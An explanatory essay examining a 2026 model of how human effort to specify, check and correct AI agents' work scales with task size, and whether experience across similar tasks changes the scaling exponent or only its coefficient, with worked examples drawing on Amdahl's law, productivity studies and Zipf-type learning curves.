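# Does learning across similar tasks change how effort scales for AI agents, or only shrink the novel part of the work?

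## The claim, and what it means for effort to scale

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a job in many steps, such as reading files, writing code, running tests and revising what it wrote. People still have to tell the agent what they want, check its output, correct mistakes and split large jobs into pieces it can manage. The more of this human work that remains as agents gain experience with a kind of job, the less a given number of people can get done with them.

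Suppose a software firm has an agent build billing systems for its clients. For the first system, people must decide many details, such as how to charge a customer who changes plan mid-month, how often to retry a failed card, and which tax rules apply to a buyer abroad. The agent cannot guess these decisions, so someone has to supply them and then check the result. By the fiftieth system, the firm has written most of these decisions into instructions, tests and reusable code, where the agent can look them up. People deal with whatever is peculiar to the fiftieth client, such as an old contract with an unusual discount.

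This is amortisation, which means working something out once and spreading that effort over every later task that reuses it. Ten hours of thought about tax rules, spread over fifty systems, comes to twelve minutes each. The task size, E, is the number of separate decisions in a task. The novel fraction, ν (the Greek letter nu), is the share of those decisions that the agent cannot settle from what it already knows. If every billing system contains 1,000 decisions, and the agent cannot settle 400 of them in the first system but only 50 in the fiftieth, ν has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05. The novelty boundary separates the decisions an agent can settle by itself from those it cannot, and 350 decisions have crossed it.

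Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, accepts all of this but denies that it changes how effort grows with task size. Shared structure across similar tasks lowers the novel fraction, but it works "by moving the novelty boundary, not changing the scaling law". If the fiftieth client wants a system twice as large, with 2,000 decisions, people face 100 novel decisions instead of 50. Doubling the first system would have raised the number from 400 to 800. Experience has cut the effort to an eighth, but it still doubles when the task doubles in size.

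Liang supports the claim with a brief argument about how AI laboratories staff their hardest problems. Liang also narrows the claim by conceding that the novel fraction of the work keeps shrinking as people and agents gain experience, and that the paper's model assumes its scaling exponent more than it derives it.

### Exponent and coefficient

Human effort, H, is the work people do to specify, check, correct and divide up a task given to agents. A simple rule relating it to task size, E, is H = c × E^a, where c is the coefficient and a is the scaling exponent. Doubling the task size doubles the effort if a = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if a = 0.5, because effort then grows with the square root of task size. The table compares three such rules, with H in hours.

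| Rule | H at E = 100 | H at E = 10,000 | Growth in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 0.5E | 50 | 5,000 | 100-fold |
| H = 0.05E | 5 | 500 | 100-fold |
| H = √E | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |

Going from the first rule to the second changes only the coefficient, but on the larger task that saves 4,500 hours, more than two years of one person's working time. Liang describes a tenfold cut in the coefficient as enormous by historical standards. The square-root rule has a lower exponent, yet on the small task it takes twice as many hours as H = 0.05E. The two rules give the same number of hours at E = 400. Beyond that point, the square-root rule takes fewer hours, and the gap keeps growing. For a task of a million decisions, the square-root rule gives 1,000 hours and the linear rule gives 50,000.

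The two effects are easy to confuse in practice. Fifty billing systems of equal size can show a falling coefficient, but measuring the exponent requires comparing large and small tasks at the same level of experience. A firm whose later projects are also larger could badly misread its own records. Suppose its first system had 1,000 decisions, 400 of them novel, and its fiftieth had 10,000, 500 of them novel. Size rose tenfold while the number of novel decisions rose by a quarter, which looks like an exponent close to zero, even if effort was exactly proportional to size at any given level of experience.

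Experience may not act on the coefficient alone. Software engineers have long used formulas of this shape to plan projects. The *COCOMO Reference Manual* estimates the person-months a program will take from its size raised to a power, which is 1.01 plus a hundredth of the sum of five ratings. One of the five is "precedentedness", or how closely the project resembles earlier ones, which the University of Southern California (USC) lists among the scaling drivers in its own manual for the model. Greater familiarity therefore lowers the exponent. If it reduces the sum of the ratings from 20 to 16, the exponent drops from 1.21 to 1.17, which saves about 9 per cent of the effort on a program of 10,000 lines and 17 per cent on one of 100,000. The exponent stays above 1 even with all five ratings at zero, so effort still grows faster than program size. The model describes people writing code themselves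 and may not carry over to agents.

Computer scientists have a shorthand for how a quantity grows that ignores its coefficient. H is O(E), read "order E", if some fixed multiple of E is at least as large as H for every sufficiently large task. Both 0.5E and 0.05E are O(E). Under O(√E), a task a hundred times larger needs at most about ten times the effort. O(log E) grows even more slowly, because each doubling of the task adds the same amount of effort. With logarithms to base 2, effort goes from 6.6 at E = 100 to 13.3 at E = 10,000. O(1) means that effort stays under a fixed limit however large the task becomes, as it might for a client who asks for a working billing system and accepts whatever passes a fixed set of tests. Strictly, the notation gives only an upper limit, so √E is also O(E). Liang uses it, as most people do informally, for the actual rate of growth.

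### The other scaling laws

In AI, "scaling law" is better known as a term for a different relationship, the one between a model's loss, a score for its errors in predicting text, and the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured this relationship. With training compute well allocated, loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is the compute, amount of data or model size, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes.

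This formula is easy to confuse with Liang's because it also has a coefficient, A, and an exponent, α. Liang's scaling law relates human effort to task size, while the machine-learning law relates a model's error to the resources used to train it and has no term for the people who later direct the model. A higher exponent is better in the machine-learning law, because error then falls faster, but worse in Liang's, because effort then grows faster with task size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the machine-learning laws as regularities inferred from observation, which may break down outside the range people have tested. Liang's linear law comes from a stylised model, and field studies and practitioners' reports are cited as consistent with it.

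### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Liang compares the model to a much older result about computers with many processors. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, doubted that such machines would be worth the trouble. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on housekeeping, the moving and arranging of data, and this seemed to have to happen in sequence. A special-purpose design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold the machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. The paper contains no equations, but Amdahl's law now usually appears as

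S = 1/((1−p) + p/N)

where N is the number of processors, p is the share of the job that they can divide among themselves, and S is the speedup. The remainder, 1−p, is serial work: steps that must wait for the result of the step before, so that extra workers cannot shorten them.

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours and p = 0.9, so ten hours are serial. Ten processors finish the other 90 hours of work in nine, so the job takes 19 hours and the speedup is 5.3. With a hundred processors it takes 10.9 hours, a speedup of 9.2. With a thousand it takes just over ten hours. The speedup can't exceed 10 because the serial work always takes ten hours.

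Teams of agents run into the same ceiling. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks, with p at roughly 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. For five agents, the formula allows speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. When subtasks were assigned in advance, teams gained most on the highly parallel sets and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, and even on the parallel sets the speedup was generally well below the ceiling. When the agents divided the work among themselves, they overwrote one another's files and spent whole rounds exchanging messages, and the median speedup across all runs was 0.88, slower than a single agent. The teams were small, and the researchers had fixed the dependencies between tasks beforehand. The study also measured elapsed time, not human effort. Ten people who finish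 a job in a tenth of the time still work the same total number of hours.

In Liang's version, agents replace processors and the novel fraction, ν, replaces 1−p. With ν = 0.1, a thousand agents could finish a job at most ten times faster. The substitution works only if novel decisions must be made one after another, which isn't always the case. When the firm builds its first billing system, the tax rules and the policy on failed cards are both novel, but two people could settle them at the same time. Novel decisions are more often serial in research, where the choice of the next experiment often depends on the result of the last one, but how often is an empirical question.

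In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) argued that people with more processors usually run bigger jobs rather than the same job. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, on a machine with 1,024 processors. For jobs of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group enlarged each simulation in proportion to the number of processors and obtained speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The parallel work grew about 1,024-fold, while serial steps such as loading and starting the program took about as long as before. Gustafson's law gives the scaled speedup on N processors as s + (1−s)N, where s is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. With s = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the speedup is about 900.

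*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misreading both. The cap of 10 and the speedup of 900 differ because Amdahl's law takes the serial share from a run on one processor, while Gustafson's takes it from the run on a thousand. At s = 0.1, an hour on the thousand processors contains six minutes of serial work and 54 minutes of parallel work. One processor would need about 900 hours for the same job, and six minutes is 0.011 per cent of that. With this smaller share in place of 1−p, Amdahl's formula also gives 900.

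So much depends on whether the serial part grows with the job, and human effort likewise depends on whether the novel part does. If a billing system for twenty countries raises twenty times as many unfamiliar points as a system for one, effort is O(E), as Liang holds. If most of the unfamiliar points lie in a core design that all twenty countries share, the novel fraction falls as the system grows, and the effort spent on novel decisions scales with an exponent below 1. Liang uses Gustafson's law more narrowly, as a reason to expect that people will use agents to do more routine work in the same time, without making faster progress on what is new. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, a post on a software engineering blog, similarly predicts that programmers will fill the time agents save with more work, until coordinating the agents becomes the limit. The post argues from how people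 have behaved with earlier machines and includes no measurements of agents.

### Three questions

Whether learning across tasks changes how effort scales depends on three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether human effort per task falls as similar tasks accumulate. The billing firm could check this by comparing the hours its people spent on the first and fiftieth systems, provided the two were about the same size.

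Over many tasks, total effort grows more slowly than the work if the number of novel decisions per system keeps falling towards zero. Here the fifty systems count as a single body of work with 50,000 decisions, and the reuse happens within it. A fall in effort per task is not enough by itself. If each system after the first few still raises 50 novel decisions, total effort from then on grows in proportion to the number of systems.

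Even if reuse removed all the effort from familiar decisions, it could leave open whether many agents working in parallel can resolve the novel ones, which no earlier task has settled, sooner than one agent can.

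## The novelty bottleneck model of March 2026

Liang treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions. The person who ordered the work wants each decision made in a particular way. The agent can guess some of these preferences from its training, its instructions or earlier projects, but people have to supply the rest.

### Four kinds of human work

The model adds up four parts of human effort: specification, verification, correction and decomposition (dividing up the job).

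Liang measures specification in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If the task contains I(T) bits of human intent and the agent can infer M of them, people must supply the remaining I(T) − M. If each novel decision needs roughly the same amount of information, this comes to about νE. The first billing system has 400 novel decisions, so it takes 400 units of specification.

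Verification takes at least c_v × E, where c_v is a positive number that depends on how far people trust the agent. Liang argues that a meaningful check must cover some minimum fraction of the output, and that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to E. Random sampling weakens the first point, because a sample of about 400 decisions gives the error rate to within five percentage points, whether the task has 10,000 decisions or a million. The sample doesn't find every mistake, so the bound still holds for a client who needs every invoice to be right, but not for one who can accept a known error rate.

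To model correction, Liang treats the agent's work as a path that strays from the intended one by a small random error at every step. Some errors cancel out, so the greatest distance from the intended path over E steps grows only as σ√E, where σ is the typical size of one error. To keep that distance within a tolerance δ, someone has to intervene about every δ²/σ² steps. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 1, that means every 100 steps, or ten times in a task of 1,000 steps and a hundred times in a task of 10,000. Each intervention puts the agent back on course, so the intervals stay the same length and the number of interventions is proportional to E. In this model, the agent never notices its own errors. An agent that runs tests and undoes its mistakes keeps returning towards the intended path, and may stray little further on a long task than on a short one.

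Decomposition gets a term of its own, c_d × E, but no derivation. Adding the four parts gives

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_c is the correction effort per decision. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping", since four quantities proportional to E must have a sum proportional to E.

The paper's one formal proposition is that effort is either linear or constant, with nothing in between. If all four coefficients are zero, people need only give some fixed opening instruction; if any is positive, H is O(E). Liang describes this as the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. The prediction depends entirely on the coefficients staying constant as tasks get larger. If ν fell from 0.4 to 0.126 as E rose from 1,000 to 10,000, specification would rise from 400 units to 1,260, which is square-root growth.

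### The five assumptions

Liang lists the assumptions behind the result and considers what would happen if each were false.

| | Assumption | Consequence if it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a limited amount of intent | One high-level instruction settles many decisions, which lowers specification by a constant factor, or at most to about E^(1−ε) |
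| A2 | Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | Agents guess some decisions correctly part of the time, but effort stays linear |
| A3 | Verification requires inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs do the checking, and verification can drop to O(1) |
| A4 | People know what they want before the work starts | If they find out along the way, effort is at least O(E); if agents pursue goals of their own, the model no longer applies |
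| A5 | The agent does not learn during a task | If ν falls as 1/t by step t, specification grows only as log E |

The two answers under A1 conflict because a constant factor leaves the exponent at 1, while E^(1−ε), with ε a small positive number, lowers it. At ε = 0.1, a task 100 times larger needs 63 times as much specification. Liang does not derive the claim that ε is small, and ε would not be small in a job where a few design choices settle most of what follows.

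Under A3, Liang introduces a second quantity, verifiability, written v, which runs from 0 for work that only people can judge to 1 for work that a machine can check completely. The numerical version is

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

so a wholly novel task takes 1.07 units of effort per decision without automatic checks and 0.22 with them. Liang also argues that checking cannot reduce ν, because knowing whether an answer is correct does not tell you what the correct answer is. Yet the formula has automatic checks removing four-fifths of the cost of novelty. The formula is the more plausible of the two. An agent with a reliable test can try one answer after another until something passes, and nobody has to supply the answer. The 0.8 is an assumed value, and how close it can get to 1 will differ from field to field.

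Liang considers the failure of A5 the most likely way for the framework to be proved wrong, but holds that no current system learns in the way that failure would require. Even if A5 failed, only specification effort would become logarithmic. By the paper's proposition, total effort would still be linear unless checking, correction and decomposition also stopped growing with the task.

### Why the simulation cannot test linearity

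Liang then simulates the model. For each decision, the program draws a random number to determine whether the decision is novel, adds one unit of specification if it is, and draws again to determine whether the agent gets it right. Every decision adds a small amount of checking, and every error the agent fails to catch adds two units of correction. The simulation leaves out decomposition. Liang runs 50 trials of each combination of four configurations and nine task sizes, which range from 10 to 5,000 decisions.

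In the first three configurations, the agent gets 95 per cent of routine decisions right but only 30 per cent of novel ones, even after someone has specified them, and catches none of its own errors. The fourth agent manages 99 and 70 per cent and catches 80 per cent of its errors. No simulation is necessary to find the average effort per decision, because it follows from these settings by arithmetic:

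| Configuration | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Sum | Simulated H/E at E = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty (ν = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.377 |
| Medium novelty (ν = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.841 |
| High novelty (ν = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 1.990 |
| High capability (ν = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

The fitted scaling exponents run from 0.999 to 1.004, and Liang writes that this confirms the prediction that better agents improve only the coefficient. But the simulations had to give exponents near 1, because each decision has the same expected cost wherever it falls and however large the task is. The expected total is therefore E times that cost, and the small deviations from 1 are due to chance. Liang does warn that the simulations only put the model into numbers and do not prove it. Testing the prediction would require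 records of the hours people spent on large and small tasks.

The breakdown of human effort is more informative than the exponents. With the weaker agent, people spend more effort correcting mistakes than specifying novel decisions. Specification takes the most effort only with the capable agent, where it makes up 0.30 of the 0.36.

When the agent already knows almost everything, the main source of effort changes again, this time to checking. In another experiment, Liang varies the share of intent the agent can infer. At 99 per cent, effort is 0.060 per decision, of which 0.05 is checking. A further formula, H = νE + 2(1−ν)log₂E + 0.05E, is meant to show that effort per decision falls towards zero when ν = 0, but the last term keeps it from dropping below 0.05. Checking therefore keeps total effort linear at this end of the range, and novelty contributes little.

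### How often people need to check

Liang has another argument for regular checks, which builds on what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the "march of nines". Getting an agent's reliability at each step from 90 to 99 per cent, and then to 99.9, takes roughly the same engineering effort each time. Meanwhile failures compound over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting through E steps without a mistake is p^E. For 100 steps, that is 36.6 per cent at p = 0.99 and 0.6 per cent at p = 0.95. To keep the chance of success above R between one check and the next, people have to look in every

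k = log R / log p

steps, rounded down. For a fixed p and R the number of checks is E/k, which is linear in E.

So far the argument is sound. Liang adds, however, that as agents improve, the frequency of checks falls "only logarithmically with capability". The formula gives a much faster decline. At R = 0.8:

| Reliability per step, p | Steps between checks, k | Checks in a task of 10,000 steps |
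|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 22 | about 455 |
| 0.999 | 223 | about 45 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 4 or 5 |

Each extra nine of reliability makes the interval between checks, k, about ten times longer, because k is close to 0.22 divided by the failure rate when that rate is small. If every nine takes the same engineering effort, as Karpathy suggests, then checking falls exponentially with that effort. Conversely, the number of nines an agent needs grows with the logarithm of the interval it has to work alone. Checking also falls quickly under the random-walk argument, since halving the size of each error makes the interval four times longer.

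The exponent is still 1 at any given level of reliability, so the slip doesn't change the linear result, but it does affect what people would see in practice. A task of 1,000 steps at p = 0.99 needs about 45 checks, and so does a task of 10,000 steps at p = 0.999. If the error rate of a firm's agents, 1 − p, fell tenfold each time its projects grew tenfold, the firm would do no more checking on large projects than on small ones.

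### Smaller teams

The model so far has one person directing agents. For n people who each have agents, Liang adds the cost of keeping the team's work consistent. The elapsed time is

T = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

where c is the human effort per decision, β is the cost of coordinating with another person, τ is how many times faster each person works with agents, and γ is the cost of combining that extra output with everyone else's. More people shorten the first term and lengthen the second. The best team size is the square root of cE/(β + γτ), and the shortest time is twice the square root of cE(β + γτ).

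Liang calculates the best team size for 5,000 decisions with β = 0.5. Without AI, c is 1, γ is 0, and the best team has 100 people, who finish in 100 units of time. With agents that double each person's output, c drops to 0.5, γ rises to 0.1, and the best team has 60 people. The best team shrinks to 32 people when agents multiply output by five, and to 18 when they multiply it by ten, where c is 0.1. The team of 18 finishes in 55 units of time.

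The best team shrinks mostly because there is less human work to share out. Cutting c to a tenth would reduce it from 100 people to 32 even if the coordination burden stayed the same. The growing coordination burden accounts for the further drop to 18. The paper, however, attributes the decline to this growing burden, which it calls the AI-era Brooks's law, after the software engineer Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a late project makes it later.

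Elapsed time at the best team size grows with √E, so a task four times as large needs twice as many people and takes twice as long. Total effort still grows linearly with task size, because doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs of people who must coordinate. For the 5,000 decisions, the model predicts a total effort of about 7,500 units without AI and about 740 with the best agents. This is a tenfold saving, with no change in the exponent relating effort to task size.

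These results assume that the cost of coordination between people stays fixed or rises. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that employ both people and AI, separates competence from coordination and reaches a different result. In its model, more competent workers raise output per head without changing the best size of the firm, while better coordination makes the best size larger. People have limited attention and lose context when they hand work over, but AI agents that can be copied may not share these limits. In Liang's formula, coordination costs would have to fall by a factor of 30, from 1.5 to 0.05, for the best team size to return from 18 people to 100. Neither model establishes whether agents can achieve that.

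### The outside evidence, then and now

Liang cites several studies of AI-assisted programming as consistent with the model. These studies compare work with more and less AI, or easier tasks with harder ones. None measures how human hours grow with task size, so at most they provide evidence about the coefficient.

The best known is a randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being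 novel to the agents. That is possible, but the trial did not measure ν. Inferring a high ν from the slowdown and then using it to explain the slowdown gives the model no independent support.

The result also reflects the tools of early 2025. In a second experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Of the developers it surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Liang reads these refusals as a sign that the value of AI depends on ν. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same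 data and offers a little support for this reading. It estimates a 12 per cent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall. However, those expectations may reflect a task's novelty, its size or how tedious it looked.

Liang also relies on surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. In the 2024 survey, each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less delivery throughput and 7.2 per cent less stability. For 2025, Liang mentions only that instability persisted, and omits the finding in DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, a reversal from the year before.

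The third piece of evidence comes from benchmarks. Liang reports that agents solved 65 to 75 per cent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from open-source software, but only 19 to 21 per cent in SWE-EVO, which requires changes across many files. The SWE-EVO tasks are larger as well as less familiar, so the gap cannot be attributed to novelty alone. Both sets of scores are for agents from 2025, and they measure how often agents succeed, not how much human effort is involved.

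Field studies from 2026 mostly find that developers produce more with AI. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that those who took up coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Self-reports are less consistent. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been before, gave the lowest figures. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly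 Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to the model. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The main estimate of individual developers' gain from AI is smaller, at 1.46 times their earlier output, and most of that gain was associated with accumulated use of the tools rather than first adoption. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in older ones. This would fit Liang's explanation of the METR trial if old code holds more undocumented decisions, though the newer repositories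 also used more modern technology.

Code review at this company partly tests the verification bound. Total output rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review spread from 19 to 84 per cent. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, far less than output. The company did not reverse changes or fix them after merging more often than before, but He and colleagues regard these as coarse measures of quality. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes clearer problems in data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers, where review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

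So c_v can fall a long way within a year, perhaps with some loss of quality. The model allows this because it requires only that c_v stay above zero, which also makes the bound very hard to refute with data of this kind.

### Amortisation and the shrinking novel fraction

The paper discusses amortisation in only three sentences, in a list of counterarguments. They contain the claim that experience merely moves the novelty boundary, the argument about laboratory staffing, and the remark that shared structure is the main way agents improve over time. The paper has no equation for how ν changes from one task to the next.

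The discussion at the end of the paper gives learning far more weight. There, ν is "a decreasing function of cumulative agent-human interaction", and its decline is the main source of AI's long-run value. Liang advises organisations to lower ν by writing down their conventions, building test suites and keeping prompts that have worked. Liang concludes that the speed of this decline, not the scaling exponent, will decide how far AI transforms work. The two passages are consistent as long as ν barely changes during any one task. Effort is then linear in the size of each task, with a coefficient that falls from task to task.

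The model also limits how much effort a falling ν can save. In the low-novelty configuration, people spend 0.38 units per decision. If experience removed every novel decision, they would still spend 0.15, with 0.05 going to checking and 0.10 to correcting the agent's mistakes in routine work. Reducing that further would require less checking or fewer agent errors, and experience with similar tasks could plausibly bring about both. Liang argues that calibrating trust takes experience in proportion to E, but a firm that has watched its agents build forty-nine billing systems already has that experience when the fiftieth begins. The passage on amortisation covers only the novel fraction, so it may understate what carries over.

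The paper appears to have drawn no published reply. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026), which appeared a month later and does not cite it, proposes a different model. It defines leverage as the hours of human work an agent replaces, divided by the hours people spend planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. Loosmore expects questions and review to shrink towards zero as people and agents build up shared memory, such as notes, templates and reusable skills. Planning does not, because every task contains some information that no memory could have anticipated, and people can convey it only at a limited rate. Loosmore also expects automated checks and other agents to take over review as memory grows. In Liang's model, they take over review only where a machine can check the output or an agent reliably verifies its own work.

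For a task that recurs N times in the same form, Loosmore divides the planning time by N, so the planning time per run approaches zero as N grows. If the surroundings change, for example through a new database format or an updated software library, people must also spend time on maintenance, which sets a lower limit on the time per run. For example, if planning a monthly billing run takes ten hours and updating the instructions takes half an hour each month, the average after twenty months is one hour per run, and it never drops below half an hour. The model contains no measurements, and Loosmore lists measuring a task's irreducible novelty as an open problem. The model also leaves open whether that novelty grows in proportion to the size of the task, which determines the exponent.

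## How the novel share falls as similar tasks accumulate

The definitions in Liang's model are enough to write an equation for effort over many similar tasks. Suppose a firm gives its agents N similar tasks of E decisions each. Let ν_i be the novel fraction of the i-th task, and let c be the human effort it takes to check one decision. Total effort is then

H = E × (ν_1 + ν_2 + … + ν_N) + cNE

where the first term is specification and the second is checking. Correcting mistakes and dividing up the work also take effort, but people have to do both for routine decisions too, so over many tasks these costs behave much like checking.

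How H grows with N depends on the sum in brackets. If ν is the same for every task, the sum is νN, and twice as many tasks take twice the effort. If ν falls and then levels off at a floor, every further task still adds the floor, so specification is again proportional to N in the long run, with a smaller coefficient. The result is different if ν never stops falling. Take

ν_i = ν_1 × i^(−α)

with α between 0 and 1. The sum is then close to ν_1 × N^(1−α)/(1−α), the area under the curve, which grows more slowly than N. At α = 0.5, four times as many tasks need only about twice as much specification. At α = 1 the total grows with the logarithm of N, and for larger α it never passes a fixed limit.

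### A worked example

The table below assumes that half of the first task is novel (ν_1 = 0.5), each task has 1,000 decisions, checking effort is 0.05 per decision, and α = 0.5. The column with a floor follows the same curve until ν reaches 0.05 at the hundredth task, then stays constant.

| Tasks, N | Specification, ν fixed at 0.5 | Specification, ν falling to a floor of 0.05 | Specification, ν falling without a floor | Checking |
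|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 9,300 | 9,300 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 504,000 | 99,000 | 500,000 |

Over the first hundred tasks, the firm would see ν fall from 0.5 to 0.05 with or without the floor, and nobody could tell from its records whether the decline was about to stop. Over 10,000 tasks, specification takes five times as much effort with the floor as without it.

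Checking takes up a growing share of total effort as tasks accumulate. Specification and checking each take 50 units on the hundredth task, and by about the 370th the firm's total checking effort exceeds its total specification effort. After 10,000 tasks without a floor, checking accounts for 500,000 of the 599,000 units. Total effort rises 42-fold between 100 and 10,000 tasks and 85-fold between 10,000 and a million, so it approaches growth in proportion to the number of tasks even though ν keeps falling. Removing the floor also saves a smaller share of total effort than of specification effort. With checking at 0.05 per decision, removing a floor of 0.05 can never save more than half of the total.

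The exponent for total effort stays below 1 only if checking also takes less effort from task to task, and whichever part of the effort falls more slowly sets the exponent. If the checking effort c also fell as i^(−0.5), 10,000 tasks would take about 109,000 units instead of 599,000. Checking effort can fall like this where checking a random sample is enough, but not where a client needs every invoice to be right.

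### Where a power law could come from

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) offers a justification for assuming that ν falls as a power of experience. It derives such a decline from how common and rare cases are distributed. Hutter wanted to explain machine-learning scaling laws and chose the simplest learner that would produce one. The learner stores every case it meets, answers correctly when a case recurs, and fails on new ones. Its error rate is therefore the chance that the next case is new. For a firm that builds billing systems, a case might be how often to retry a failed card, which the agent can look up once someone has answered it.

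Rank the cases from most to least common, and let the k-th come up with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive number. Frequency lists of this shape follow Zipf's law, and they turn up in many kinds of data. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. After n decisions, the learner has probably met every case with a probability above 1/n, and has probably not met most of the rarer ones.
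2. The case with a probability of about 1/n has a rank K for which K^(−(1+a)) is roughly 1/n, so K is roughly n^(1/(1+a)).
3. The combined probability of all cases ranked below K is proportional to K^(−a), which is n^(−a/(1+a)).

The chance that the next decision is new therefore falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 1, the exponent is 0.5, as in the worked example. The most common case then makes up 61 per cent of all decisions and the second most common 15 per cent. The chance of a new one is about 7 per cent after 100 decisions and 0.7 per cent after 10,000. If the frequencies are flatter, with a = 0.1, making a hundred times as many decisions lowers the chance by only a third.

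Adding up the chance of a new case over n decisions gives the total number of different cases, n^(1/(1+a)), which also grows more slowly than n. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law. The number of different words in a text grows as its length raised to a power β, where β is below 1. The share of words that are new then falls as n^(β−1), so α in the worked example corresponds to 1 − β.

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) measured β in records of several activities. The last two columns are calculated from those values of β.

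| Activity | What counts as new | β | α = 1 − β | Fall in the new share after 100 times as much activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books from Project Gutenberg | A word's first appearance | 0.45 | 0.55 | 13-fold |
| Listening on Last.fm, by artist | An artist new to the listener | 0.56 | 0.44 | 8-fold |
| Listening on Last.fm, by song | A song new to the listener | 0.68 | 0.32 | 4-fold |
| Editing Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit to a page | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3-fold |
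| Tagging on del.icio.us | A new tag, or a user's first use of one | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3-fold |

Against these figures, α = 0.5 looks optimistic. With the exponent for tagging, the 10,000 tasks in the worked example would need about 845,000 units of specification rather than 99,000, and specifying a task would take more effort than checking it until about the 35,000th task. The comparison is rough, because listening to songs and writing books are not much like directing an agent. The Wikipedia figures also count a page as new to each contributor, even if others have edited it before. Agents that share a memory could reuse what any of them had already encountered, so their novel share might fall faster.

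Hutter calls the learner a toy model and does not know whether the link between the two exponents holds outside it. A test on real text partly supports it. For the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but over longer stretches the error fell faster than the fitted curve. A file contains a limited number of different words, and once the learner has met nearly all of them, the chance of a new one falls exponentially. A narrow line of work could behave the same way. If clients only ever asked 1,000 different questions, all equally common, 37 per cent of questions would still be new after the first 1,000, but only 0.7 per cent after 5,000. The firm would never have to supply more than 1,000 answers, however many systems it built.

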